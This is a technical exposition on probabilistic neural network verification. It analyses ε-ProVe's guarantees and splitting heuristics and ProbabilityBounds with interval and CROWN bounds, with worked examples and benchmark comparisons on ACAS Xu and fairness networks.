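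The purity guarantee covers only how much of a box is unsafe. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) calls Wilks's guarantee "weaker" than some alternatives because it doesn't limit how far an output can fall below the sampled minimum. The lack of a limit doesn't affect the unsafe fraction, which depends only on the sign of g, but it could matter for a shield if some violations are much more dangerous than others.

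### How the grid argument gives coverage

Purity alone is easy to achieve, because a method that returns no boxes has no impure ones. The coverage part of the theorem is meant to rule out this empty result.

We assume that each input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and that ε-ProVe always cuts boxes in half until their sides have length ε. These smallest boxes form a grid. We also assume that the safe region consists of boxes whose sides are all at least kε long, for some whole number k of at least 3. The edges of these safe boxes needn't lie on grid lines.

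For example, with two inputs and ε = 1/8, suppose a safe rectangle runs from 0.05 to 0.7 along x1 and from 0.2 to 0.8 along x2. The shorter side is 0.6, or 4.8ε, so k = 4. The grid cells wholly inside the rectangle run from 0.125 to 0.625 along x1 and from 0.25 to 0.75 along x2. They cover an area of 0.25, which is 64% of the rectangle's 0.39.

Only the two end cells along a side can be partly outside the box, so a side of length w loses less than ε at each end. The remaining share is more than (w − 2ε)/w, which is at least (k − 2)/k. In d dimensions, the grid cells that lie fully inside the box fill at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it. For the rectangle, this lower bound is 25%, well below the actual 64%.

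The rest of the proof shows that ε-ProVe finds these cells. If it keeps splitting until a safe cell is a box on its own, every sample there is safe and it labels the cell correctly. It can lose the cell only by labelling a larger box around it unsafe. With high probability, this doesn't happen when the cell takes up more than 1 − R of the larger box. The larger box could be the whole region, with volume 1, so the theorem requires ε^d > 1 − R, or

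R > 1 − ε^d.

### How weak the coverage factor is

Even when this condition holds, the guaranteed coverage falls quickly as d grows:

| k | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 22 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 0.4% | 0.000000003% |
| 10 | 64% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 96% | 90% | 64% |

A guarantee of 90% requires k to be at least 39 with two inputs, 96 with five and 419 with 22. No side of a box can be longer than 1, so ε can be at most 1/k. Splitting boxes down to that size takes 12, 35 and 198 successive splits respectively, even for a region that is entirely safe.

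The published runs stopped at 18 splits. With five inputs, that is enough to halve every input three times, so ε = 1/8 and k is at most 8. The best possible coverage guarantee is then (6/8)^5, or 24%, though actual coverage was much higher, at about 98% on network 2_1. With 22 inputs, even k = 3 requires cutting every input at least twice, or 44 splits, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the navigation networks.

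Slanted borders cause a more basic difficulty because boxes can't fill the safe region exactly, so no suitable k exists for the running example or for most trained networks. The proof still works for boxes inside the safe region. On an 8 × 8 grid, 54 boxes are wholly safe and cover 84.4% of the square. If ε is 1/512, their sides are 64ε long and the factor is (62/64)², or 93.8%. ε-ProVe would then have to return at least 79.2% of the square as safe, compared with a true safe rate of 87.5%. Marzari and colleagues don't make this extension, but the theorem needs something like it to be useful for real networks.

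### The condition that the published runs miss

After 18 halvings, the smallest box has 2^(−18) of the region's volume, or about 0.0004%. The coverage part therefore requires R to be above 99.9996%, and the 99.5% used in the experiments is far too low. With 3,500 samples per box, the condition allows only seven successive halvings.

With 18 halvings, 10,000 boxes and 99.9% confidence, meeting it would take about 4.2 million samples per box, 1,200 times as many as Marzari and colleagues used. If the running time grew in proportion, the 18.9-second run on ACAS Xu network 4_3 would take more than six hours. The exact count, which gives certainty, took 8 hours 46 minutes for that network.

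The splitting rule widens the gap. The theorem assumes that each split produces equal halves, or at least that each part keeps some fixed fraction of the box, but the rule in the main experiments can leave very thin slices. One of the two impure boxes in the exact check has an area of 8 × 10^(−8), nearly 50 times smaller than 2^(−18). A guarantee down to that size would require about 200 million samples per box.

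A simpler bound avoids both k and the condition on R. Purity also applies to the boxes labelled unsafe, so if their total volume is U, at least R × U of the region is truly unsafe. Combining this with the bound on the safe rate gives

R × U ≤ unsafe fraction ≤ 1 − R × S.

The confidence is the same as for purity alone, because a box that could plausibly receive one wrong label has practically no chance of receiving the other. In the running example with 18 splits, S is 87.45% and U is 12.45%, so the unsafe fraction lies between 12.39% and 12.99%. This interval includes the true 12.5%, and its width comes from the leftover boxes and the purity allowance. The published tables give only the upper end, but any run of ε-ProVe produces both ends.

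## Five splitting rules tested in ε-ProVe

When a box contains both safe and unsafe samples, ε-ProVe has to choose an input to cut and a value to cut it at. Marzari and colleagues tested five rules for this choice:

- H1 cuts the longest side of the box at the median of the safe samples along that side.
- H2 cuts the longest side at the mean of the safe samples.
- H3 picks an input at random and cuts at the median of the safe samples.
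- H4 picks an input at random and cuts at their mean.
- H5 compares all the inputs and picks the input and value that best separate the safe samples from the unsafe ones.

All five rules reuse the samples that ε-ProVe has already drawn in the box, so choosing a cut takes no extra runs of the network. The main published results use H5. CountingProVe also cuts at a median, but it computes that median from the unsafe samples.

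### The first cuts on the running example

In the running example, inputs with x1 + x2 < 0.5 are unsafe. Both sides of the square have length 1, so we assume that ties are broken in favor of x1. On a vertical line at x1, the safe part has length 0.5 + x1 up to x1 = 0.5, and length 1 beyond that. The total safe area is 0.875, of which 0.375 lies to the left of x1 = 0.5. The median divides the safe area into two halves of 0.4375, so it lies 0.0625 to the right of 0.5, at 0.5625. The mean is about 0.548. H5 cuts at 0.5, where the unsafe triangle ends.

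In each case the right-hand part is wholly safe. The second cut falls on x2 and settles another part:

| Rule | First cut | Share settled | Second cut | Share settled after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | x1 = 0.5625 | 43.75% | x2 = 0.611 | 65.6% |
| H2 | x1 = 0.548 | 45.2% | x2 = 0.599 | 67.2% |
| H5 | x1 = 0.5 | 50% | x2 = 0.5 | 75% |

H1 and H2 cut past the tip of the triangle, so a strip of safe inputs stays in the mixed box. H3 does worse because it chooses at random which input to split. After the first cut at 0.5625, it has an even chance of picking x1 again. It would then cut at 0.329, and both parts would still be mixed.

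After two cuts, H5 has only the quarter-square at the origin left, and the diagonal divides it in half. No further cut can separate the two classes there. A vertical cut anywhere inside it leaves unsafe points at the bottom of both parts and safe points at the top of both. The same holds for horizontal cuts, by symmetry. If the cut lies a share t of the way across, the unsafe points on the left and the safe points on the right together make up

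½ + t − t²

of the square. This peaks at 75% when t = ½, so on a diagonal border the best-separating cut is just a halving.

H5 gains most when the border is parallel to an axis. If the unsafe set is x1 < 0.3, H5 needs only one cut near 0.3, but H1 cuts at 0.65. H1 then cuts x2, because that side is now longer, and both resulting boxes still contain safe and unsafe points.

### What "best separate" means

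Marzari and colleagues describe H5 in words and with a drawing, in which the cut goes through the outermost safe sample. They don't give a formula for how well a cut separates the samples, and different formulas lead to different cuts. On the full square of the running example:

- Settling as much area as possible gives a cut at 0.5.
- Minimizing Gini impurity, a score common in decision trees that averages p(1 − p) over the two parts, gives a cut at about 0.32. This cut settles nothing, although it does the most to reduce the variance of a sampled estimate with proportional samples.
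- Counting the unsafe points on the left and the safe points on the right gives no useful cut at all. At least half of every vertical line is safe, so moving the cut away from the edge only lowers the count.

The published boxes for Model_2_68 suggest that H5 doesn't always settle as much as it could. Two of them span x1 from 0.69992 to 1, one with x2 from 0 to 0.2563 and the other with x2 from 0.2563 to 0.4007. The exact counter found no violations in either, so they form one wholly safe rectangle. ε-ProVe never splits a wholly safe box, so it must have cut at 0.2563 while the box still extended above 0.4007. A cut at 0.4007 would have settled the whole rectangle at once. Anyone reproducing the results should look up the score in the code, which has a dedicated branch in *ProbVerNet*.

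The drawback of cutting at an outermost sample is that the cut can miss part of the unsafe region. In the running example, the unsafe triangle narrows to a point at x1 = 0.5, so with 3,500 samples the largest x1 among the unsafe ones is typically about 0.48. A cut there leaves the tip of the triangle in the right-hand part. The tip takes up only about 0.04% of that part, but about two times in three at least one of the next 3,500 samples lands in it, and ε-ProVe then has to cut again to remove a thin strip. H1's cut at 0.5625 settles less area but leaves a right-hand part that is entirely safe, so ε-ProVe labels it correctly at the first attempt.

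### Results on three networks

Marzari and colleagues ran each rule on one network from each family, with the settings from their main experiments. Each cell gives the number of safe boxes, the reported safe rate and the time. The H3 and H4 safe rates for ACAS Xu come from the first version of the paper.

| Rule | Model_2_20 (2 inputs) | MN_3 (22 inputs) | ACAS Xu 2_1, φ2 (5 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
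| H1 | 731; 78.91%; 0.5 s | 1,196; 53.14%; 81 s | 3,540; 97.32%; 29.1 s |
| H2 | 678; 79.01%; 1.2 s | 739; 53.08%; 102 s | 1,613; 97.24%; 39 s |
| H3 | 2,319; 78.63%; 1.9 s | over 5 minutes | 22,853; 83%; 260 s |
| H4 | 1,757; 78.8%; 2.9 s | over 5 minutes | 31,515; 78.09%; 300 s |
| H5 | 355; 78.5%; 0.4 s | 845; 52.95%; 75 s | 2,462; 97.47%; 26.9 s |
| Reference safe rate | 79.1% | 55.93% | 99.25% |

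The main results give 335 boxes for H5 on Model_2_20 instead of 355, with the same safe rate and time. One of the two box counts is probably a misprint.

### The choice of dimension

H1 and H3 both cut at the median, and H2 and H4 both cut at the mean, so the rules in each pair differ only in how they choose which input to cut. On Model_2_20, choosing the input at random multiplies the number of boxes by 3.2 with the median and by 2.6 with the mean. On ACAS Xu, the factors are 6.5 and 19.5, and the runs take eight or nine times as long.

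Accuracy also suffers. On ACAS Xu, the H4 run gives an upper bound of 21.9% on the unsafe fraction, 29 times the sampled value of 0.75%. The H2 run gives an upper bound of 2.76%.

The shape of φ2's input region probably explains most of the gap on ACAS Xu. In the networks' scaled units, each angle spans 1, the distance about 0.08 and each speed 0.05. If we halve the longest side 18 times, each angle gets six cuts and each of the other inputs gets two. If we choose the input at random each time, each gets 3.6 cuts on average, so more than half of the cuts go to the three inputs with narrow ranges.

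A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the border depends only on the two angles, and every cut is a halving. The unresolved volume is then proportional to the average width of the final boxes along the angles. Six cuts leave a width of 2^(−6), or 1.6%. With random choices, each cut has a one-in-five chance of halving a given angle, so the average width is

(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½)^18 = 0.9^18 ≈ 15%.

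The ratio is 9.6. In the published results, the safe rate falls 8.4 times as far below the reference under H3 as under H1, and 10.5 times as far under H4 as under H2. If all five inputs had the same range and mattered equally, the expected ratio would be about 1.7.

The H5 result suggests that only four or five of MN_3's 22 inputs affect the border much. A random rule would make only about four of its 18 cuts on those inputs, so most boxes would stay mixed until the limit. A full tree of 18 levels would take about 12 minutes at the speed of plain sampling, so H3 and H4 would have finished eventually, but with a poor result.

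Splitting along a bad dimension also weakens the purity guarantee slightly, because more boxes have to be tested. Judging by its running time, the H3 run on ACAS Xu could have tested up to 124,000 boxes, about three times as many as 3,500 samples per box can cover at 99.9% confidence. With that many boxes, the confidence would drop to about 99.7%.

One weakness of the longest-side rules is that they depend on the inputs' units. With φ2 in feet, feet per second and radians, halving the longest side would use all 18 cuts on the distance and the two speeds and never cut an angle. H5 uses only the order of the samples along each input, so rescaling an input doesn't change its choice. *Closing the Loop* (2026) criticizes the longest-side rule more broadly for ignoring how the network depends on each input.

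### The choice of split point

The choice between median and mean matters less, and neither is consistently better. When the rule cuts the longest side, switching from the median to the mean reduces the number of boxes by 7% on Model_2_20, 38% on MN_3 and 54% on ACAS Xu, and changes the safe rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. When the rule cuts a random side, the mean reduces the number of boxes by 24% on Model_2_20 but increases it by 38% on ACAS Xu, where it also lowers the safe rate by almost five percentage points.

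The large difference between H1 and H2 on ACAS Xu must arise deep in the tree. At the start, more than 99% of the samples are safe and spread almost evenly, so the median and the mean both lie within about 1% of the midpoint. They differ only in boxes with a large or lopsided unsafe part.

Oddly, H2 returns fewer safe boxes than H1 but takes 26% longer on MN_3 and 34% longer on ACAS Xu. Marzari and colleagues report that a single split takes roughly as long under every rule. If so, H2 must have tested more boxes than H1, and the extra ones must have ended up unsafe or unresolved. The published comparison counts only safe boxes, so a developer who wants to build a shield from the unsafe boxes can't tell which rule produces the fewest.

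H5 chooses both the input and the split point differently from H1 and H2, so comparing it with either one doesn't show which change matters. Testing two more rules would have settled this. One would cut the longest side at the best-separating value, and the other would cut the best-separating input at the median.

### Is H5 the best rule?

Marzari and colleagues consider the best rule to be the one that returns the fewest boxes in the shortest time at a similar safe rate. They conclude that H5 gives the best trade-off on all three networks.

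H5 is the fastest rule on every network, though its lead over H1 is only 7% to 20%. On Model_2_20 it also returns about half as many boxes as H1 or H2. But on ACAS Xu, H2 returns 34% fewer boxes than H5. On MN_3, H5 is faster than H2, but H2 returns 13% fewer boxes and has a slightly better safe rate. Marzari and colleagues describe H5's improvement over H2 on MN_3 as not significant and suggest that the larger number of inputs is the reason.

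H5 is not the most accurate rule either. On Model_2_20, its safe rate is the lowest of all five rules, at 0.6 points below the exact value, while H2's is 0.09 points below. On MN_3, H5 has the lowest safe rate of the three rules that finished. Its safe rate is the highest only on ACAS Xu.

The split limit may partly explain the lower safe rates. A cut that removes a thin strip uses one of the 18 splits but leaves the rest of the box almost as large as before. Allowing a few more splits might raise these rates to match the others, but it would take more time and produce more boxes. A fairer test would run every rule until it reaches the same coverage, then compare the number of boxes and the time taken. Marzari and colleagues set coverage targets in this way in their later work on random trees.

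H5 is still a sensible default because it is fast and doesn't depend on units. H2 is probably better for producing a short list of safe boxes if the inputs are on comparable scales. Neither rule took more than two minutes on any of these networks, so a developer can run both and keep the better result. Choosing between two runs at most doubles the permitted error probability, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

### A similar comparison with proven labels

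Three networks are too few to rank the rules with confidence, and a later experiment suggests that the ranking changes from one task to another. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared longest-side cuts with cuts based on samples, using ACAS Xu networks and a nine-input controller that lands a rocket. Their tool proves its labels instead of estimating them from samples, and it weights inputs by a bell-shaped distribution, so they report the unresolved probability instead of the unresolved volume.

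Their sample-based rule picks the cut with the lowest value of

spread of the outputs within the two parts ÷ L^α,

where L is the range of the samples along the input and α is 0.05. Dividing by L^α favors long sides, but only slightly: a side ten times as long lowers the value by 11%. Li and colleagues also tried mixed versions, which begin with longest-side cuts and switch to sample-based ones at a set threshold.

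| Rule | Rocket controller | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Longest side throughout | 91.9% unresolved; 30 s | 6.5% unresolved; 279 s |
| Switch at 0.75 | 91.9%; 30 s | 3.4%; 212 s |
| Switch at 0.5 | 91.9%; 31 s | 3.4%; 195 s |
| Switch at 0.25 | 91.9%; 30 s | 3.8%; 211 s |
| Sample-based throughout | 24.7%; 23 s | 6.1%; 349 s |

On the rocket controller, the sample-based rule performs far better than the longest-side rule. On ACAS Xu, the two rules leave about the same probability unresolved, but the sample-based rule is slower. A mixture performs better than either rule there.

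On the rocket controller, the mixed versions' results match those of the longest-side rule to four decimal places, so these versions probably never switched rules. This would make sense if the threshold refers to the probability already resolved, because longest-side cuts resolved only 8% there. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether mixing helps with nine inputs.

Li and colleagues attribute the ACAS Xu result to the shape of the boxes. Early cuts along the longest side keep boxes from becoming elongated, and elongated boxes have looser proven output bounds. ε-ProVe doesn't compute such bounds, so this benefit may not carry over. Still, a mixed rule would be easy to add and might combine H2's even coverage with H5's speed.

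### The missing midpoint rule

The five rules do not include the most obvious one, which is to halve the longest side. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses it to divide difficult verification problems, and *Closing the Loop* describes it as the simplest rule for splitting inputs. It is also close to the equal halving that ε-ProVe's coverage proof assumes. Without it, the experiment can't show whether splitting at the median, the mean or the best-separating value is any better than splitting at the midpoint.

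*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) discusses the same choice for a different problem, where the boxes contain parameters of a random process. Equal splits give small regions with simple bounds, typically powers of two, but their positions don't depend on the samples. This matters little when the border is diagonal, as in the quarter-square of the running example, but a border parallel to an axis can require many extra cuts.

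Another option is to choose the input carefully and still cut at the midpoint. Marzari and colleagues take the halving assumption from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal. ReluVal bisects the input with the largest product of width and gradient, where the gradient measures how strongly the output responds to that input. Other verifiers choose the input using bounds on the output, and *ReCIPH* reports that such a rule can reduce the number of subproblems by up to one or two orders of magnitude. In ε-ProVe, H5 could choose the input using the samples instead of the gradient, and the cut would still go through the midpoint. This might keep most of H5's advantage, given how much the choice of input matters in the published results.

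### Cuts that leave thin slices

The coverage guarantee holds for unequal cuts only if each part contains at least a fixed share β of the box, and none of the five rules ensures this. If a mixed box contains only one safe sample, that sample is both the median and the mean of the safe samples, so H1 to H4 cut exactly there, however close it is to the edge. H5 can also cut right beside an edge if the best-separating sample lies there.

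An implementer could enforce the condition by moving any cut that falls too close to an edge. But even a mild limit greatly increases the number of samples the coverage proof requires. With β = 0.4, the smallest box after 18 cuts could have 0.4^18 of the region's volume, or about 7 × 10^(−8). That is about 55 times smaller than with halving, so the proof would need about 55 times as many samples per box.

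The purity guarantee holds wherever the boxes are cut, so a user who needs only that guarantee can choose a rule based on speed or the number of boxes. A user who also needs the coverage guarantee should cut at the midpoint.

### How much the runs might vary

Marzari and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds. Each rule depends on the samples, and H3 and H4 also choose inputs at random, so the number of boxes will change from run to run. The two box counts for H5 on Model_2_20 differ by 6%, either because they come from separate runs or because of a misprint.

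Variation of that size couldn't explain the worse results from random inputs on ACAS Xu, but it could reverse some of the closer results, such as the 7% difference in boxes between H1 and H2 on Model_2_20. Even a few repeats would help. Marzari and colleagues average their new method's results over three random initializations in their work on random trees. Ten runs of H1, H2 and H5 on all three networks would take about an hour in total.

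## The same loop with proven bounds

Like ε-ProVe, ProbabilityBounds tests a box, settles it if it can and otherwise splits it, but it computes proven bounds on the output instead of drawing samples. Boetius and colleagues designed it as the core of PV (Probabilistic Verification), a tool that checks statements about probabilities. Throughout a run, it gives lower and upper bounds on the unsafe fraction that hold with certainty, so the user can stop whenever the gap between them is small enough. It splits ordinary bounded inputs at the midpoint, so it only has to choose which input to split.

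### Interval arithmetic on a small network

The simplest way to compute the bounds is layer by layer with interval arithmetic, as in ProVe. A small network from *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) shows how this works. Its inputs are x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and it computes

z1 = 2x1, z2 = x1 − x2, y = −ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2).

An output below −0.5 counts as unsafe, so g = y + 0.5. The calculation has three steps:

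1. z1 lies between −2 and 2. The smallest z2 combines the smallest x1 with the largest x2, so z2 lies between −2 and 1.
2. ReLU never decreases, so we can apply it to both ends of a range. ReLU(z1) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(z2) between 0 and 1.
3. y therefore lies between −2 and 1, and g between −1.5 and 1.5.

The true range of y is −2 to 0. An output of 1 would require x1 ≤ 0 to make the first ReLU zero and x1 = 1 to make the second one equal to 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't detect this conflict because it treats the two nodes as independent, although both depend on x1.

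After a cut at x1 = 0, z1 and z2 are both at most zero in the left half, so y is exactly 0 there and the whole half is safe. In the right half, the computed range of y is still −2 to 1.

### Linear bounds

Boetius and colleagues mainly use CROWN, a method that keeps track of the shared inputs. When a ReLU's input z can have either sign, CROWN bounds the ReLU between two straight lines, as ProVe_SLR does. For z between l and u, both methods use the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l), but CROWN's lower line is 0 if |l| ≥ u and z otherwise. CROWN then works backwards from the output, substituting one layer at a time, until it has a linear expression in the inputs.

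In the right half of the example, z1 is never negative, so ReLU(z1) is simply 2x1. Since z2 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z2) is at most (z2 + 1)/2. This gives

y ≤ −2x1 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 0.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2.

The right-hand side is largest at x1 = x2 = 0, where it equals 0.5. The true maximum is 0, so CROWN's bound is half as far off as the bound from interval arithmetic.

The difference can decide whether a box needs another cut. For the box with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between 0.25 and 0.5, interval arithmetic gives y ≤ −0.25, which isn't low enough to prove that the box is unsafe. Both ReLUs are active throughout the box, so CROWN gives y = −x1 − x2, which is at most −0.75. This proves that the box is unsafe, so it needs no further cut.

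Shrinking a box can loosen CROWN's bounds. For a single ReLU with inputs from −3 to 2, CROWN's lower bound is 0. For inputs from −1 to 2, CROWN switches to the other lower line and the bound drops to −1. An implementer can avoid this by keeping the parent box's bounds whenever they are tighter, since they also hold in the smaller box. Boetius and colleagues prove that CROWN's bounds still converge to the true output as a box shrinks to a point.

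### The loop

ProbabilityBounds starts with the whole region as one box, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the N unresolved boxes with the largest probability. With uniform inputs, these are the boxes with the largest volume.
2. Compute bounds on g for all N boxes in parallel.
3. If a box's lower bound on g is at least zero, the box is safe, so subtract its probability from the upper bound on the unsafe fraction.
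4. If a box's upper bound on g is negative, the box is unsafe, so add its probability to the lower bound.
5. Report the two bounds.
6. Cut each remaining box in two.

Step 1 takes the largest boxes first because settling them narrows the gap most.

In the running example, g = x1 + x2 − 0.5 increases with each input, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range on any box. We assume N is large enough to include every unresolved box and that cuts alternate between x1 and x2. We count a box as unsafe if its upper bound is exactly 0, since g then reaches 0 only at a corner.

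| Round | Boxes tested | Boxes settled | Bounds on the unsafe fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 | right half: safe | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | upper left quarter: safe | 0 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | none | 0 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 4 | one safe, one unsafe | 0.0625 to 0.1875 |
| 7 | 8 | two safe, two unsafe | 0.0938 to 0.1563 |
| 19 | 512 | 128 safe, 128 unsafe | 0.1245 to 0.1255 |

In round 2, for example, x1 ≥ 0.5 in the right half, so g is at least 0 there and the upper bound falls to 0.5. In the left half, g is between −0.5 and 1, so ProbabilityBounds cuts that half at x2 = 0.5.

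By round 19, ProbabilityBounds has tested 1,535 boxes, as many as ε-ProVe did with 18 splits. Its interval of 12.45% to 12.55% is certain, whereas ε-ProVe's wider interval of 12.39% to 12.99% holds with 99.9% confidence. This example favors ProbabilityBounds because the bounds are exact here. They are looser in a deep network, so a box may need many more cuts before a proof succeeds.

The certainty also has a practical limit. Boetius and colleagues don't account for floating-point rounding, though they note that an implementer could add this.

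### Inputs that are not uniform

The bounds on g don't depend on how likely the inputs are. A different distribution changes only the weight of each box and the order in which ProbabilityBounds processes the boxes.

Suppose that x1 and x2 in the running example are independent and tend to be large, with density 2x on the interval from 0 to 1. The probability that an input lies between a and b is then b² − a², so a box has probability

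(b1² − a1²)(b2² − a2²).

The true probability of a failure is 1/96, or 1.04%, although the unsafe volume is still 12.5%. The boxes and labels are the same as before. After round 5, the unsafe box at the origin has probability 0.0625², or 0.39%, and the two unresolved boxes have 1.17% each, so the bounds are 0.39% and 2.73%.

The method needs a formula for the probability of a box. Independent inputs with standard distributions have one, and so do mixtures and Bayesian networks built from such distributions. Correlated normal inputs don't, but they can be written as Ax + μ, where the components of x are independent standard normal variables. One can then add Ax + μ to the network as an extra first layer and split boxes in x instead. Dependence between inputs was a weakness of qCORAL, and this handles one common kind.

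When an input has no upper or lower limit, ProbabilityBounds cuts its range first at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the tail is too unlikely to matter. For a categorical input such as marital status, a cut separates one value from all the others.

PV combines several of these probabilities. One fairness rule requires the hiring rate of a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for an advantaged group. If the disadvantaged group's rate is between 30% and 36% and the advantaged group's is between 40% and 45%, their ratio is between 0.67 and 0.90, so the rule may or may not hold. If more rounds narrow the rates to 34–35% and 41–42%, the ratio is at least about 0.81 and the rule holds.

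### Three rules for choosing the input

Boetius and colleagues consider three rules:

- LongestEdge cuts the longest side of the box.
- BaBSB tries a cut along every input, computes interval bounds for both halves, and keeps the cut that brings one half closest to being settled.
- BaBSB-LongestEdge-k uses BaBSB but switches to LongestEdge at every k-th level of the tree.

BaBSB is a variant of a rule from Bunel and colleagues. The score of a cut is

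max(larger lower bound of the two halves, −(smaller upper bound of the two halves)).

A positive score means interval arithmetic already settles one of the two halves. In the network from Swisa and Katz, cutting x1 at 0 gives a left half with g = 0.5, so the score is 0.5. Cutting x2 at 0.5 gives one half with g between −1.5 and 1.5 and another with g between −1.5 and 1, so the score is −1. BaBSB therefore cuts x1 and settles half of the region.

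LongestEdge also cuts x1 here, because x1 has the wider range. But unlike BaBSB, LongestEdge depends on the inputs' units, as H1 and H2 do. BaBSB needs two extra interval calculations per input for each box, but these take little computation compared with CROWN when there are only a few inputs.

### How a rule can get stuck

A bad rule can stop the bounds from improving, but it cannot make them wrong, because ProbabilityBounds settles a box only when it has a proof.

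In the running example, suppose a rule only cuts x1. Every strip to the left of x1 = 0.5 runs from x2 = 0 to x2 = 1, so it contains both safe and unsafe points, no matter how thin it is. The bounds therefore stay at 0 and 0.5 however many cuts the rule makes.

BaBSB can make this mistake. Consider another function of two inputs between 0 and 1:

g = |x2 − 0.5| + 0.1x1 − 0.25.

A ReLU network can compute this function, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The unsafe set is a horizontal band around x2 = 0.5 that covers 40% of the square. Cutting x2 at 0.5 leaves the lowest point of the band in both halves, so neither lower bound improves and the score is −0.25. Cutting x1 at 0.5 raises the lower bound of the right half slightly, which gives a score of −0.2. BaBSB therefore cuts x1. Cutting x1 also scores higher in every later strip, so BaBSB would never cut x2, and the bounds on the unsafe fraction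 would stay at 0 and 1.

The implementation rounds the bounds to four decimal places and breaks ties at random. After about ten cuts of x1, the two scores are equal, so the implementation may cut x2 instead. By then there are about a thousand strips, and each one has to be cut separately.

The convergence proof rules out such cases with three conditions. ProbabilityBounds must eventually take every box that has positive probability, every side of every unresolved box must shrink towards zero, and the bounds on g must tighten as a box shrinks. The proof also assumes that g equals 0 with probability zero. Taking the most probable boxes first meets the first condition, and CROWN meets the third. BaBSB fails the second because it can neglect an input when splitting.

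Alternating BaBSB with LongestEdge fixes this. If every k-th level uses LongestEdge, an input that BaBSB keeps skipping eventually has the longest side, and LongestEdge cuts it. With k = 10, the first nine levels in the band example cut x1 and the tenth cuts x2. A smaller k would cut x2 sooner but would use BaBSB's information less often.

The published definition of the second condition is slightly too weak. It requires only that some part of a box is eventually cut along each input, but the proof works only if this holds for every part that remains unresolved. LongestEdge and the alternating rule both meet this stronger requirement when the inputs are bounded. The proof applies to a new rule only if that rule meets it too.

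### How the rules compare

Boetius and colleagues tested the rules on 18 fairness problems from an earlier tool, FairSquare. The networks have two or three inputs and only one or two hidden nodes. Each run had a limit of 15 minutes.

| Rule for choosing the input | Bounds | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| LongestEdge | CROWN | 8 of 18 |
| BaBSB | CROWN | 18 of 18 |
| BaBSB-LongestEdge-10 | CROWN | 18 of 18 |
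| BaBSB | interval arithmetic | 14 of 18 |

LongestEdge was the fastest rule on four easy problems but failed on ten others. Differences in units probably explain part of this, because the inputs include age, years of education and, for one network, yearly capital gain. The alternating rule was slightly slower than BaBSB, but its proof of convergence seems worth the extra time. CROWN was faster than interval arithmetic on every problem.

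In these tests, the choice of which input to split mattered more than the quality of the bounds. But the networks are tiny, and Boetius and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on ACAS Xu. In the earlier tests of ε-ProVe's rules on ACAS Xu, cutting the longest side worked nearly as well as the best rule.

All three rules failed on one problem. The original input distributions allow impossible values such as negative ages. With realistic limits, PV solved 17 of the problems in three seconds or less but ran out of time on the last one, which had taken 56 seconds with the original distributions. Boetius and colleagues suggest that the network has a complicated border in a region that became more probable. So a problem's difficulty depends on both the border's shape and how much probability lies near it.

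They also measured the effect of adding input variables, using networks that predict income from census data. PV took 219 seconds with four variables and 1,314 seconds with seven, but it couldn't finish in an hour with eight. Between four and seven variables, the number of possible inputs grew about 800-fold, from 38,000 to 31 million, while the time grew only sixfold. Using boxes therefore saves a lot of work compared with testing every possible input, but the time still grows with the number of variables.

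### Counting violations on ACAS Xu

For φ2, Boetius and colleagues ran ProbabilityBounds with CROWN and BaBSB on the three ACAS Xu networks that ProVe_SLR had counted:

| Network | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 hour | ProVe_SLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 0.96% to 1.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) |
| 4_9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.03% to 0.51% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) |
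| 5_8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.90% to 2.66% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |

Every interval contains the exact value. ProbabilityBounds ran on a four-core desktop processor from 2013 without a graphics card, while ProVe_SLR used a much newer machine that had a graphics card.

ProbabilityBounds can rank some networks by safety within a minute. In that time, it proves that 5_7 violates φ2 more often than 4_9 does, with a violation rate of at least 1.99% for 5_7 and at most 1.55% for 4_9. CountingProVe's intervals for these two networks overlapped, so they couldn't be used to determine which was safer.

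Progress then slows because, as in ε-ProVe, halving the gap with five inputs takes about 16 times as many boxes. An hour allows roughly 60 times as many boxes as a minute, so the gap should shrink by a factor of 60^(1/4), or 2.8. The actual factors are 2.7 for 4_3 and 2.6 for 5_8. For 4_9 the factor is 7.4, about as expected if only three inputs mattered.

At this rate, narrowing the gap for 4_3 from 0.62 to 0.1 points would take about two months on the same computer. ProVe_SLR computes exact counts within hours, so it probably relies on a precision limit as well as faster hardware.

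Two other ACAS Xu properties were much harder. After an hour, the bounds were still 0% to 30.45% for φ7 on network 1_9 and 0% to 15.23% for φ8 on network 2_9.

### Proven and sampled labels side by side

Within ten seconds, ProbabilityBounds found tighter upper bounds than the rerun of ε-ProVe on two of the three networks. Its advantage is smaller against ε-ProVe's results from a larger test on 36 networks, which Boetius and colleagues also report. In that test, ε-ProVe's upper bounds for the same three networks were tighter than in the rerun, at 2.43%, 0.39% and 3.38%. ProbabilityBounds needed a minute to beat the first and 30 seconds to beat the third, and it didn't beat the second within a minute. Boetius and colleagues don't explain why ε-ProVe's results differ between the two tests.

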